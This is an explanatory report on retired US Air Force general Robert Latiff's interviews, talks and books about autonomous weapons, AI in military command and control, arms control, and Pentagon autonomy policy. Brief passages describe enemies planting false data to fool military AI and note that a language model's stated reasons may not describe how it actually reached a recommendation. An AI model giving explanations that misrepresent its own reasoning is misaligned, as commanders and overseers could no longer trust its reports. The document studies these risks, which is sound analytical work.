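# Robert Latiff's interviews, podcasts and talks on future war and AI

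## Who Robert Latiff is and where he has spoken

Robert H. Latiff is a retired US Air Force major general who oversaw the development of advanced weapons and later taught the ethics of weapons at the University of Notre Dame. He has written two books for general readers, *Future War* (2017) and *Future Peace* (2022). In interviews, broadcasts and talks connected with them, he has discussed autonomous weapons, the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in military command, and how countries come to start wars. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Latiff distrusts such weapons but is not a pacifist, and he spent three decades in the institutions that would build and buy them.

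### The officer and his doubts

Latiff studied at Notre Dame on a military scholarship, earning a degree in physics and a doctorate in materials science. He then joined the Army, where he commanded a tactical nuclear weapons unit. After transferring to the Air Force, he commanded the operations centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, which watches for air and missile attack on North America. PaperCity (2017) listed these posts when it announced one of his talks. He also led research on advanced weapons for both the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency. His last post was at the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that builds and runs American spy satellites, where he directed advanced systems and technology. He retired in 2006 and went to work for a defence contractor.

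His career best supports his claims about how armed forces and their suppliers decide what to develop and about what a command post is like, because he has seen both first-hand. His knowledge of machine learning (building software by fitting it to data instead of writing its rules by hand) comes mostly from study, since the current wave of it came after he left the service. He has kept in touch with the field through committees of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, and through a part-time research post at George Mason University.

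Latiff's doubts began with Iraq. He had supported sending troops to Afghanistan after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed one of his neighbours. Freedman (2014) reported in *A General in a Classroom Takes On the Ethics of War*, a profile for the *New York Times*, that Latiff found the case for invading Iraq so weak that he thought of leaving the Air Force over it. A four-star general who had mentored him said there was no point, because nobody would notice the conscience of a mere brigadier. He stayed, rose to major general, and reluctantly signed orders that extended soldiers' deployments. He winced at the photographs from Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American guards abused detainees. He told Freedman that his failure to act on his disgust "still claws at" him.

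Latiff's second worry was about research. He told Harshaw (2017), in *Nobody's Ready for the Killer Robot*, an interview for Bloomberg View, that he had never heard anyone ask, either when he was in uniform or when he was a contractor, whether they should be doing some of the research. Asked for examples, he named synthetic biology, whose ultimate implications he said nobody really knows, and work on the lethal effects of electromagnetic energy on people. He called some of the work "a little scary", though perhaps not unethical, and objected that the question never came up. He had told Freedman much the same three years earlier, and had counted himself among the officers who for many years thought soldiers should get whatever they needed with as few obstacles as possible.

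Latiff was recalling all of this years later, after he had made a second career of the subject, though his account is somewhat more credible because it does not flatter him. It contains two separate complaints. The first is that the decision to fight in Iraq was a bad one, and that decision did not depend on any new weapon. The second is about the unasked question about research, which concerns the means of fighting and would have applied even without the invasion. His first book grew mainly out of the worry about research, while Iraq is more prominent in his second.

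### The Notre Dame course

Latiff told McGuinness (2023), in *Researching ethical warfare technology*, that he called Notre Dame's Reilly Center for Science, Technology, and Values one day to say what was bothering him. The centre asked him to help build a course and then to teach parts of it. The course became "The Ethics of Emerging Weapons Technologies", an undergraduate philosophy class. In *Technology as a Challenge to Peace* (2022), an essay for the philosophy journal *Existenz*, Latiff says the class was introduced in 2010. The Reilly Center (2014) says he proposed it that year and was co-teaching it for the third time in early 2014, so the first class may have met somewhat later.

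The course applies just war theory to new weapons. The theory asks when going to war is justified (*jus ad bellum*) and what conduct is permissible once a war has begun (*jus in bello*). When Freedman sat in on the opening session of 2014, about 35 students had enrolled, among them officer cadets, engineers and students of peace studies. The syllabus covered drones, cyberwarfare, robotics, data mining and the enhancement of soldiers by drugs or prostheses, and included readings from Thucydides and Thomas Aquinas. Latiff began with Pope Innocent II's 1139 ban on using the crossbow against Christians, then went on to the bombing of Dresden, the atomic bombs, and Agent Orange, the toxic defoliant that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. He told the class that Agent Orange was expedient and helped soldiers find the enemy, but contended that nobody had thought about the long-term consequences.

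Throughout the semester, the class discussed whether having a weapon is a reason to use it, and how a country that does use it can stop others from doing the same. At the end, small groups each wrote a policy for the ethical use of a next-generation weapon. Latiff told Harshaw that many students first responded to the new weapons by saying the country had to have them, but reconsidered once he asked about the ethics. This is his impression of his own class, and nobody seems to have measured the effect.

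Latiff also sees a use for just war theory beyond judging weapons. In *Can we trust killer robots and drones to act ethically*, an article for the website MercatorNet, Zeiger retells Latiff's story of an Army chaplain who had served several tours in the Iraq war with a unit that lost several soldiers under a weak commander. The chaplain wished that every soldier understood just war theory, because it gives them "an emotional structure" that softens what war does to them. In the chaplain's experience, purely utilitarian talk about combat made the moral injuries worse. One chaplain's testimony proves little about soldiers in general, but it helps explain why Latiff worries about people leaving the battlefield, a theme he took up in a *New York Times* opinion article that Zeiger discusses. Latiff argued there that fear, remorse and empathy restrain soldiers, and that distance can weaken those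 feelings.

Latiff soon drew national attention. In 2013 he and Patrick McCloskey, a member of the Reilly Center's advisory board, published an opinion article in the *Wall Street Journal*. McCloskey later recalled its title in *Closer to the Robo-Rubicon* as "With Drone Warfare, America Approaches the Robo-Rubicon". That November NBC broadcast a film about the course in "What Would You Fight For?", the university's promotional series. Freedman's profile followed in February 2014. In a recap of the *Just Future Wars* conference at the Reilly Center, Gamez credits this press coverage with leading to Latiff's first book. Latiff says in the Harshaw interview that someone asked him to write a book "nominally but not totally" based on the course.

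### The two books

Latiff wrote *Future War* in 2015 and 2016. He argues in it that weapons technology is changing faster than the public, soldiers and political leaders understand, and that a country that does not work out the moral consequences in time will lose control of what it builds. He judges the new weapons by just war theory and the laws of armed conflict, and says the United States should follow those standards even when its adversaries do not.

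Latiff worries that killing becomes impersonal as machines take over the fighting and ranges grow. Soldiers who no longer fear for their lives may then behave worse, and leaders who no longer fear losing many soldiers may fight more readily. Thompson, an Air Force captain who reviewed *Future War* for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, praised its survey of technologies and its grounding in the law. But he wrote that the two chapters at the end, where Latiff blames politicians, the media and the military for public ignorance of war, "border on diatribe". He also warned that, despite the phrase "new global battlefield" in its subtitle, the book does not examine how or where future wars will be fought.

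The point about leaders concerns *jus ad bellum*, and it became the subject of the sequel, *Future Peace*, which Latiff wrote between 2018 and 2020 while in residence at the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study. He argues that faith in advanced weapons tempts leaders towards war, while the speed and complexity of computerised forces make it easier to enter one by mistake. An overstretched military and an inattentive public leave little to prevent either. He wrote that the new technologies "may actually increase the chances of war", a passage quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *New book addresses dangers of technological warfare* (2022).

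In his *Existenz* essay, Latiff writes that *Future War* was more about justice in war, while *Future Peace* is mostly about justice in the decision to go to war. The technology he examines also changed. *Future Peace* concentrates on AI in command and control, which is the people, networks and procedures through which commanders learn what is happening and give orders. It also covers decision-support systems, software that analyses information and recommends targets or plans while a person gives the order. Such software is not an autonomous weapon, but if the person relies on a bad recommendation, it can contribute to escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict past a threshold that a participant considers significant.

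A few more terms recur in his interviews. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. Directive 3000.09 is the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Testing and evaluation means checking, before and during use, that a weapon or its software does what it should. This is easier for an expert system, an older kind of AI that applies rules written by specialists, than for machine learning, which may have no written rules to inspect.

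### The record of his appearances

Latiff has spoken often, but only a few occasions left a text that reliably records what he said. The best are two interviews from December 2017, Harshaw's and the Marketplace Tech conversation that Wood and Schwab (2017) published in *How will technology change war?*. Both are edited transcripts, so they stay close to his wording but leave some of it out. His *Existenz* essay is better still as evidence of what he thinks, since he wrote it himself. It answers four critics of *Future Peace* who had met him in an "Author Meets Critics" session. The issue is dated spring 2022, but the essay discusses the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, and *Existenz* first published it on 22 February 2024.

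There are recordings of three broadcast conversations with Latiff. *How The Next War Will Be Different* (2017) is from an hour-long talk show on KERA, a Texas public radio station. *L2L Robert H. Latiff* is from a WRUU radio programme about books. *Episode 571 New Weapons and Ethics* (2023) is from Project Save the World's podcast on global dangers.

Two of the talks are known only through other people's summaries, which need more care. Onur Kolcak, a doctoral student, summarised a talk at Southern Methodist University in Texas. According to Kolcak, Latiff thought it very likely that AI and robotic soldiers would soon take over direct combat, and warned that a country with strong conventional forces could still be attacked through its data and power grid. Kolcak dates the talk to 29 August but gives no year. He calls *Future War* new, and the other launch events began in October 2017, so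 the most likely year is 2018. The second summary is *Artificial Intelligence and Military Engagement*, by Francesca Martini, an intern at The Common Good, which hosted Latiff in May 2019. Martini draws on his talk for her own article, so the claims in it are not necessarily his.

For some of his other appearances, little more than a notice remains. These include a talk on the *Future Peace* project to fellows of the Institute for Advanced Study and a physics seminar on the same subject a few months later. At the time of the first talk, his stated interests were AI in military command and the potential for inadvertent war.

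| Date | Occasion | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Notre Dame television feature, NBC | Short film |
| 7 February 2014 | *New York Times* profile | Article by Freedman, with quotations |
| 2 October 2017 | *Think*, KERA | Audio and a short description |
| 9 October 2017 | World Affairs Council talk | Announcement by PaperCity |
| 18 December 2017 | Marketplace Tech | Edited transcript by Wood and Schwab; audio |
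| 30 December 2017 | Bloomberg View | Edited transcript by Harshaw |
| 29 August, probably 2018 | Southern Methodist University talk | Summary by Kolcak |
| 2018 or later | *Listening to Literature*, WRUU | Audio |
| 10 May 2019 | Common Good Forum talk | Article by Martini |
| 17 September 2019 | Institute for Advanced Study talk | Description |
| 10 February 2020 | Notre Dame physics seminar | Title and host |
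| 11 April 2022 | Launch of *Future Peace*, Notre Dame | Announcement by the University of Notre Dame |
| 5 June 2023 | Notre Dame Graduate School interview | Article by McGuinness, with quotations |
| 27 September 2023 | Episode 571, Project Save the World | Video and audio; the podcast's page also advertises a transcript |
| 22 February 2024 | Reply to four critics, after a session of unstated date | Full essay by Latiff |
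| 26 September 2025 | *Just Future Wars* conference, Notre Dame | Recap by Gamez |

The Reilly Center held the 2025 conference in Latiff's honour. Gamez gives the date as Friday 26 September without a year, but 2025 is the only year since *Future Peace* appeared in which that date fell on a Friday. The speakers covered drone warfare between Russia and Ukraine and who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Latiff closed the day with reflections on his military and academic service, but Gamez quotes none of them. No interview, podcast or talk by him from 2026 was found, and Khan's March 2026 review of his books contains no new statement from him. His most recent detailed statement is therefore the *Existenz* essay of February 2024.

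## The December 2017 interviews: autonomous weapons and why he prefers arms control to a ban

In December 2017, a few months after *Future War* appeared, Latiff gave two interviews twelve days apart. Molly Wood, host of the radio programme Marketplace Tech, asked mostly how technology was changing war and the people who fight it. Tobin Harshaw of Bloomberg View asked whether anyone could control that technology. Harshaw began with a letter that Elon Musk and other technology executives had sent to the United Nations that summer, urging a ban on "killer robots". Latiff shared much of their alarm and told Harshaw that he was "very much against lethal autonomy", but he thought a ban was the wrong approach.

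### The just-war argument

Harshaw asked which new technologies raise the biggest questions for the just war tradition. Latiff chose AI and autonomy, "largely because humans are not involved". He recalled that Augustine and Thomas Aquinas asked whether the killer has the right intention and the authority to kill, and whether the act protects the innocent and prevents unnecessary suffering. He left implicit that if a machine selects and attacks a target alone, there is no killer whose intention or authority anyone can examine. He also did not believe that anybody, even in the business, could demonstrate that such systems do what they should.

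Only a person can have intention and authority, so better engineering could not give them to a weapon, even one that hit only combatants every time. Testers can, however, measure how well a weapon protects the innocent. A good enough test programme would therefore answer Latiff's objection if it is that nobody has shown these weapons to be reliable, but no test could answer it if it is that no person makes the decision. He did not tell Harshaw which he considered more basic. His 2024 essay leans towards reliability, since he accepts there that weapons with AI have a role under proper command and calls for intense testing.

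The argument also has trouble with a weapon that a human commander chose to launch. Somebody has to switch an autonomous weapon on, and that person has intentions and a place in a chain of command, so Latiff's questions apply to the commander much as they apply to a gunner who fires a shell over a hill. But the commander may not know anything about the particular target. Suppose a ship's captain sets the air-defence system to fire automatically while missiles are coming in. The engagement lasts minutes, nearly everything in range is a missile, and the captain intended to shoot down missiles. Then suppose an officer sends a drone to search a district all day for armed men. The officer meant to kill enemy fighters, but formed no intention about the man the drone finds, who may be a farmer with a rifle or a fighter trying to surrender.

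So the claim that humans are not involved is too strong. The objection gets stronger as a commander leaves the machine more time, a larger area and a wider variety of targets, so it supports limiting those things better than it supports condemning every autonomous weapon. Latiff could reply that the commander's good intention matters little if nobody can show that the weapon will carry it out. This is a fair reply, but it depends almost entirely on his claim about trust.

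### Distance, guilt and memory

With Wood, Latiff talked more about soldiers than about machines. When she asked what happens as people move away from the battlefield, he called the implications frightening, because the enemy becomes "nothing more than an icon on a screen". In the transcript by Wood and Schwab, he adds that a sensor can report where enemy soldiers are, how many there are and how many weapons they have, but not their state of mind. A soldier on the ground can assess the state of the battle and decide whether to press an attack.

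This point is about judgement and is separate from his worry that distance weakens fear and remorse. It applies equally to remote pilots and autonomous weapons, since both depend on sensors. Wood pointed out that drone pilots often have severe post-traumatic stress, and Latiff agreed. If a screen turned people into icons, its users should suffer less. One explanation is that drone crews may watch a person for hours or days before killing him, which could make them feel close to him despite the distance. A weapon that selects its own targets removes that watching, so Latiff's warning fits it better than the drones he and Wood were discussing.

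Wood then asked about medicine for traumatised soldiers. Latiff had spoken with defence researchers working on the brain and thought much of their work was good, including artificial limbs that people control by thought. But he said of the brain that "anything you can read you can write", meaning someone could change a person's thoughts. Wood asked whether a soldier might then forget the war and be too willing to fight again. Latiff said yes, and that drugs could already "pretty much" do this. He mentioned discussions of giving soldiers drugs on the battlefield to make them forget, and called a soldier without guilt "really kind of scary".

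The scientific evidence here is thin. Latiff named no drug or experiment, and reading the signals that move an artificial hand is far from writing a memory. His moral worry doesn't depend on writing memories, however. He values guilt because it restrains people, and a drug that merely dulled it would weaken a restraint that autonomous weapons lack altogether. But the same drug might spare a veteran years of misery. Latiff's example concerned the battlefield, where forgetting could affect what a soldier does next, and he did not say whether he would object to the treatment after the war.

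### Why he rejects a ban

Harshaw told Latiff that the campaign for a ban sounded like "do-gooder nonsense". Latiff disagreed, and said he had told campaigners who contacted him that their intention was right but their approach was wrong. He did not think bans ever worked. He expected developed countries not to join this one, and thought that any banned work would continue in secret, where nobody could police it.

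He proposed arms control instead of a ban. He said the United States, Russia and China would build these weapons regardless, so they should agree to limits, let one another verify compliance and, above all, try to stop the weapons from spreading. He expected North Korea and the Islamic State to get some of the technology eventually, but he still thought containment would be a step forward.

"Bans never work" is an overstatement. Latiff's own course opens with a ban that failed, the medieval prohibition on crossbows, but the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans an entire class of weapons, and the United States, Russia and China all joined it. Syria used chemical weapons after joining, so the ban is not fully effective. The convention also provides for inspections, which shows that a ban can include verification. Latiff's proposal differs from a ban mainly in that the great powers would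 keep some of the weapons, and might therefore sign.

Harshaw then asked how anyone could verify an agreement, since AI is easy to hide, while nuclear weapons need a vast industrial base and material that is hard to make and hard to hide. Latiff called this "the question of the day" and admitted that he had no pithy answer. He pointed to the flights that the United States and Russia then made over each other's territory, and suggested that inspectors would need to go into laboratories. He thought the major powers were good at estimating one another's real capabilities from what they saw.

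Since then the precedent has weakened. The flights took place under the Open Skies Treaty, which the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Laboratory visits are also unreliable, because software determines whether a drone waits for a person's approval before attacking, and its owner can change the software after the inspectors leave. Latiff said an arms-control regime would still be better than a ban, under which inspectors would be looking for a needle in a haystack. But hidden software defeats inspection under either. A limit may even be harder to check than a ban, because inspectors would have to count or measure weapons instead of only having to find one. His preference for arms control therefore rests on who would sign it, since he gave Harshaw no reason to think it would be easier to verify.

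The inspectors would also need to know what to count. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Gregory Reichberg, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, is one of the four critics whom Latiff answered in 2024. In *Risks of Weaponry Integrated with Artificial Intelligence*, Reichberg (2024) writes that countries could at least agree on safety, because none of them wants to harm its own people or start a war by accident. He cites a proposal by Mitt Regan and Jovana Davidovic that countries publish the criteria by which they test AI weapons. By publishing, a country would signal to rivals that they would not lose out by testing just as carefully. This would build some confidence without laboratory inspections, though a country could publish strict criteria and ignore them.

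Reichberg also asked Latiff whether the best course was to ban machine learning from military targeting if rules and guidelines could never make it safe enough. Reichberg considers the campaigns for a ban "increasingly quixotic". Latiff replied that a ban would be "neither feasible nor advisable", because weapons with AI are useful in combat and could give the leading forces an advantage. In 2017 he had argued only that a ban would not work, but by 2024 he was also arguing that it would give up useful weapons. This does not prove he had softened on lethal autonomy, since many weapons with AI fire only when a person approves.

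### The case for a treaty and the UN talks

Latiff's reply leaves unanswered several arguments in the technology executives' letter, which Harshaw quotes. The signatories feared that despots and terrorists would turn autonomous weapons on civilians and that hackers would take them over. They also argued that there was little time to act, because the technology would be hard to contain once it was out. This last argument is a good one, because it is easier to outlaw a weapon before armies depend on it, and Latiff himself told Harshaw that autonomy was "going to sneak up on us". Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) renewed the case just before governments met in Geneva this November, warning that a failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

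Campaigners have also moved away from the blanket ban that Harshaw described. Most now want a treaty that forbids some autonomous weapons, especially those that target people, and regulates the rest. That is closer to the limits Latiff favors than his exchange with Harshaw suggests. They still disagree, largely about whether to go ahead without the great powers. Latiff sees little use in doing so, while supporters of a treaty hope that a rule most countries accept would put pressure on the others.

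The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block an agreement. Reichberg wrote in 2024 that the discussions had largely broken down, but they continued. Midway through the November 2026 review conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On 20 November the conference let the expert group continue drafting rules until 2028 but did not agree to negotiate a new protocol, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The experts are to recommend whether the rules should be legally binding.

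Nine years after the interview, Latiff's doubts about a ban look sound. But his alternative has not succeeded either, because the United States, Russia and China have not agreed to limits verified by inspection.

### What the Pentagon's policy requires

Near the end of the Bloomberg interview, Latiff said that under the Defense Department's 2012 policy a real human "always has to be in the loop". He approved of the rule and complained that nobody had followed up on it. But the department never made such a rule. Its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

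The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* sorts weapons by whether a human is in the loop, on the loop (able to watch and halt an attack) or out of the loop. The directive has provisions for all three.

| Weapon | What the operator does | Rule in 2012 | Main change in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous (human in the loop) | Selects the target or a specific group of targets | Ordinary approval | Senior review if the weapon also has an autonomous mode |
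| Supervised (human on the loop) | Watches and can halt the attack | Ordinary approval for defending crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but not for targeting people | Ordinary approval also covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles |
| Fully autonomous and lethal (human out of the loop) | Switches it on | Three senior officials must approve before development and again before fielding | Substantially modified versions need fresh approval |

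In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence could waive every part of the senior review except the legal check.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) states that the requirement for human judgement does not mean a human in the loop. A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. "Appropriate" is "a flexible term" with no fixed level that suits every case, according to a 2018 US government paper quoted in its *Defense Primer*. Latiff was thus praising a safeguard that he wanted but the Pentagon had not adopted. American policy accepts a commander who makes a decision at launch and none afterwards, a figure his just-war argument leaves out.

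### The dispute over enforcement

His complaint about follow-up is better supported. Latiff told Harshaw that the department had never issued guidance on how to implement the policy, and that a recent report by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, had made no recommendations on lethal autonomy. He called this a "head-in-the-sand approach". The 2012 directive did include criteria for reviews and testing, but the department's 2023 revision gave a senior official the job of issuing implementing guidance. Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the original, wrote in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that it was safe to assume people inside the department had been asking for such guidance. He added that under the old text, nothing in the buying process required anyone to ask whether a weapon needed the senior review.

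The rest of the 2023 revision was mixed. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) kept the phrase about appropriate human judgement word for word. It added a requirement that weapons keep their attacks within a geographic area, as well as a period of time, consistent with the commander's intentions. This helps with the drone that searches a district all day, because it narrows what the commander leaves to the machine. But the requirement for testing changed from "ensure" that a weapon would work as expected to provide "sufficient confidence", which Scharre considered softer. The new wording is also a tacit concession to Latiff, who had doubted that anyone could demonstrate more. An official quoted by the Department of Defense called the whole revision "a clarification, not a major change".

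Critics agreed that little had changed and saw this as a problem. Human Rights Watch (2023) said the department had missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the old text, including the key phrase about judgement. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has been active in drone attacks abroad.

Reichberg was more favourable, citing the "stringent review process" in the new directive as evidence that the department understood the risks, perhaps better than Latiff acknowledged. Latiff answered that the department's efforts were positive as far as they went, but that acknowledging a problem was not the same as doing something about it. Contractors do most of the department's research, he wrote, and "if it is not in the contract, words are meaningless". He added that the department had issued no regulations or contract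 language on AI for its suppliers to follow. He praised European efforts for being specific and enforceable, although the European Union's AI Act exempts systems built only for military use.

Latiff's complaint describes the directive accurately, because the directive applies to the department's own bodies. It affects contractors indirectly, since a company cannot sell the Pentagon an autonomous weapon that senior officials refuse to approve. But those officials review weapons only before formal development and before fielding. Binding contract terms would govern the work in between, when a former weapons developer would expect the important choices to be made.

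*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reported that on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against it. Latiff had worried that suppliers would ignore any principle missing from their contracts, but in this case the Pentagon tried to use contract language to remove restrictions that the supplier wanted to keep.

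On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego's office says the order aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, warned that hasty changes could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, though he urged Congress to require human judgement by law. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

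Congress has come closer to what Latiff asked for. It has already passed a law requiring the Pentagon to report any waiver of the directive within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the review process into law. It would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the Pentagon keep records of how weapons select targets and of failures and near misses. Liang notes that the House version is vaguer and leaves more to the Pentagon, and reports that the office meant to do the testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. That cut would make Latiff's demand for proof harder to meet, whatever the law requires.

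In 2017 Latiff wrongly expected autonomy to arrive unnoticed. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that officials had set deadlines for organising it.

### His forecast about China

Latiff believes the great powers will build these weapons regardless, partly because of how he saw the race between them. When Wood asked whether the United States, the "biggest dog" in the fight, was also the smartest, Latiff replied that it was not so much any more. He said China was putting an enormous amount of money into AI and "probably will exceed if they haven't already exceeded" the United States. Twelve days later he told Harshaw that America still had an advantage in autonomy and cyberwarfare, and that he worried more about electronic warfare,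 meaning the jamming or destruction of electronics. The statements are compatible if he meant AI research in general with Wood and particular weapons with Harshaw, but he did not explain.

So far the forecast has not come true for the most capable AI models. In December 2026 the strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. Latiff gave no date, so he could still be right. A lead of months also fits what he told Harshaw, that any edge the Pentagon regained through new technology would not last nearly as long as the one it had enjoyed in precision weapons. A ranking of public models is also weak evidence of whose armed forces have the better autonomous weapons, which negotiators of an arms-control agreement would need to know.

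## The May 2019 talk: how AI in military command could escalate a conflict

In the 2017 interviews, Latiff talked mainly about weapons that attack on their own. On 10 May 2019, at the Common Good Forum, an annual public policy event, he said the most worrying use of AI was in command and control, where it advises the people who give orders. The Common Good's *Major General Dr. Robert Latiff* gives the talk's title as "Artificial Intelligence & Warfare".

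### What Latiff said and what Martini added

The written record of the talk is Martini's article, which also contains her own research. When she writes that Latiff warned, argued or explained something, the claim is presumably his. She does not say that the figures on Chinese research, the Rand Corporation paper on nuclear deterrence or the list of treaties that the United States has left came from him, so she probably added them herself. Two quotations beside photographs of him have no named speaker. One contrasts the military's promise not to let a computer pull the trigger with its work on software that suggests when to pull it. It sounds like Latiff, but he may not have said it.

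Latiff began by saying that people often overstate what AI can do, and that its development need not end with robots ruling humans. He still called it an "incredibly powerful tool" that needs careful examination before armed forces use it for matters of life and death. Martini then writes that AI could help by learning from decades of records how to prevent combat injuries, working out what supplies troops need, and taking over boring or dangerous jobs. She does not say that these examples came from the talk, but they fit his later views. In his 2024 essay, Latiff named logistics as a field where AI is less prone to trouble because the data arrive in an orderly form.

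### Three worries about the software

Latiff said that AI systems cannot explain their decisions. If a program labels a lorry as a missile launcher, its operators cannot find out which feature of the image misled it, so they do not know what to correct. He also said that false data, planted by an enemy or introduced by accident, can fool these systems, and that a system may then reach an extreme conclusion that harms its own side. Commanders, he said, "do not very much like surprises", but because nobody can fully explain the systems, nobody can fully test them. Testers can try only some cases, and without knowing how a program works they cannot safely infer what it will do in the rest. An enemy makes this harder by looking for the cases the testers missed.

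The worry about testing has held up well. An otherwise optimistic 2025 analysis in The Republic of Agora found that the Defense Department did not seem to be developing the tools to systematically assess the accuracy of military AI. It argued that such systems could make up for many American weaknesses, provided commanders could predict their effects.

The claim about explanations needs updating. Martini describes military AI as "narrow", meaning that each program does one kind of task, such as recognising images or playing chess. Armed forces now also use general-purpose language models, which give reasons when asked. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe several years of US Army trials of such models in planning and command exercises, and write that nobody has explored their true effect on human judgement. A staff officer can ask a model why it recommended one plan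 over another. But the answer is also generated text and may not describe the computation that produced the recommendation, so the commander has to decide whether to believe it.

Reichberg, one of the four critics, objected that *Future Peace* was "tarring the entire endeavor" of military AI. His counterexample was the Aegis Combat System, which defends warships against missiles. Aegis is mainly an expert system, a method engineers understand very well, and years of rigorous tests have also improved the crews' training. Reichberg judged that its benefits outweigh the known risks, and thought most of Latiff's reservations applied only to neural networks, the kind of machine learning behind modern image recognition.

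Latiff called this "a valid comment". He now separated expert systems, built on orderly data and professional experience, from machine-learning systems, including large language models, trained on vast amounts of data that may be biased or sparse. This was a substantial concession, because his complaints about explanation and testing apply much less to expert systems. It weakens his argument about command less, because much of the new command software uses machine learning.

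### How advice could turn into escalation

According to Martini, Latiff said that the US military had become more bellicose in recent years, and that AI in a command centre would pick up this trend and produce more aggressive combat plans. She does not report how he thought the AI would pick it up, but the most likely route is its training data. If a navy has answered most incidents at sea by sending a warship closer, a program trained on its records will tend to recommend the same response.

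In *Future Peace* Latiff writes that fast decisions "may crowd out the opportunity for diplomatic efforts or negotiations". Patrick Bratton of the US Army War College, another of the four critics, quotes this passage in *Accidental Escalation and Future of War and Peace* (2024). A commander who has two minutes instead of an hour can do little more than approve or refuse, with little time to ask what the warship is supposed to achieve. The other side then sees a warship approaching, without knowing that a program suggested it, and reacts. Latiff wrote in 2024 that American aggressiveness and investment in weapons often prompt other countries to do the same. The other side's reaction also becomes new data for the program, so its next recommendation starts from a more hostile situation.

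Each of these steps could fail. By the same logic, a program that learned from a cautious navy would recommend caution, and its designers could make it always offer a conciliatory option. People can also reject its recommendations. Bratton quotes a 2008 Rand study: "weapons do not escalate; rather, people escalate with weapons". He reads Latiff as warning that automation could take this choice away from leaders who want restraint, even when a person formally makes the decision.

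Researchers can test whether officers defer to software. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a military target. The cadets then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. They were less prone to automation bias (relying too much on a machine's advice) than members of the public of similar age and education. This is mildly reassuring, but the cadets were taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, with no enemy and no superior waiting. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate. If the testing Latiff wants leads to reliable systems, commanders could therefore become less watchful.

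Latiff proposed mostly diplomatic solutions in the talk. He argued that agreements between countries might do more for peace than military strength, and he wanted the United Nations to agree on responsible use of AI.

### Stanislav Petrov and the USS Vincennes

Latiff also said that AI cannot come up with empathetic or counterintuitive solutions. Martini illustrates this with the example of Stanislav Petrov, though it is unclear whether Latiff or Martini chose it.

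On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental ballistic missiles. Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer in the bunker that received the alert. In *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, Malvisi (2026) recounts that Petrov broke protocol by refusing to report it as a confirmed strike. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The alert was false because the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as launches.

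Unlike Oko, Petrov had an idea of what an American attack ought to look like. This is a good reason to keep people who can bring in outside knowledge and are allowed to doubt. But a programmer could have written his main reason as a rule to treat a handful of missiles as a probable fault. It is hard to know beforehand which rules a crisis will require. Petrov also didn't control any missiles. His superiors would have had to decide what to do with his report, so nobody can be sure that a different officer would have started a war.

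People also remember Petrov because he was right to distrust the machine. Kahn and colleagues describe a case in which distrust was a mistake. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. They write that the ship's Aegis system, the same well-tested system that Reichberg recommends, had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Both Petrov and the crew compared the machine's output with what they expected. Petrov expected a real attack to be enormous, so he doubted a warning of a small one. The crew of the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats and expected an attack from the air.

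### Accidents that nobody intends

In *Future Peace*, Latiff calls the American military a "giant armed nervous system". He argues that global connections, growing hostility and automated decision systems have together created an "unstable equilibrium", in which one unexpected event could lead to war.

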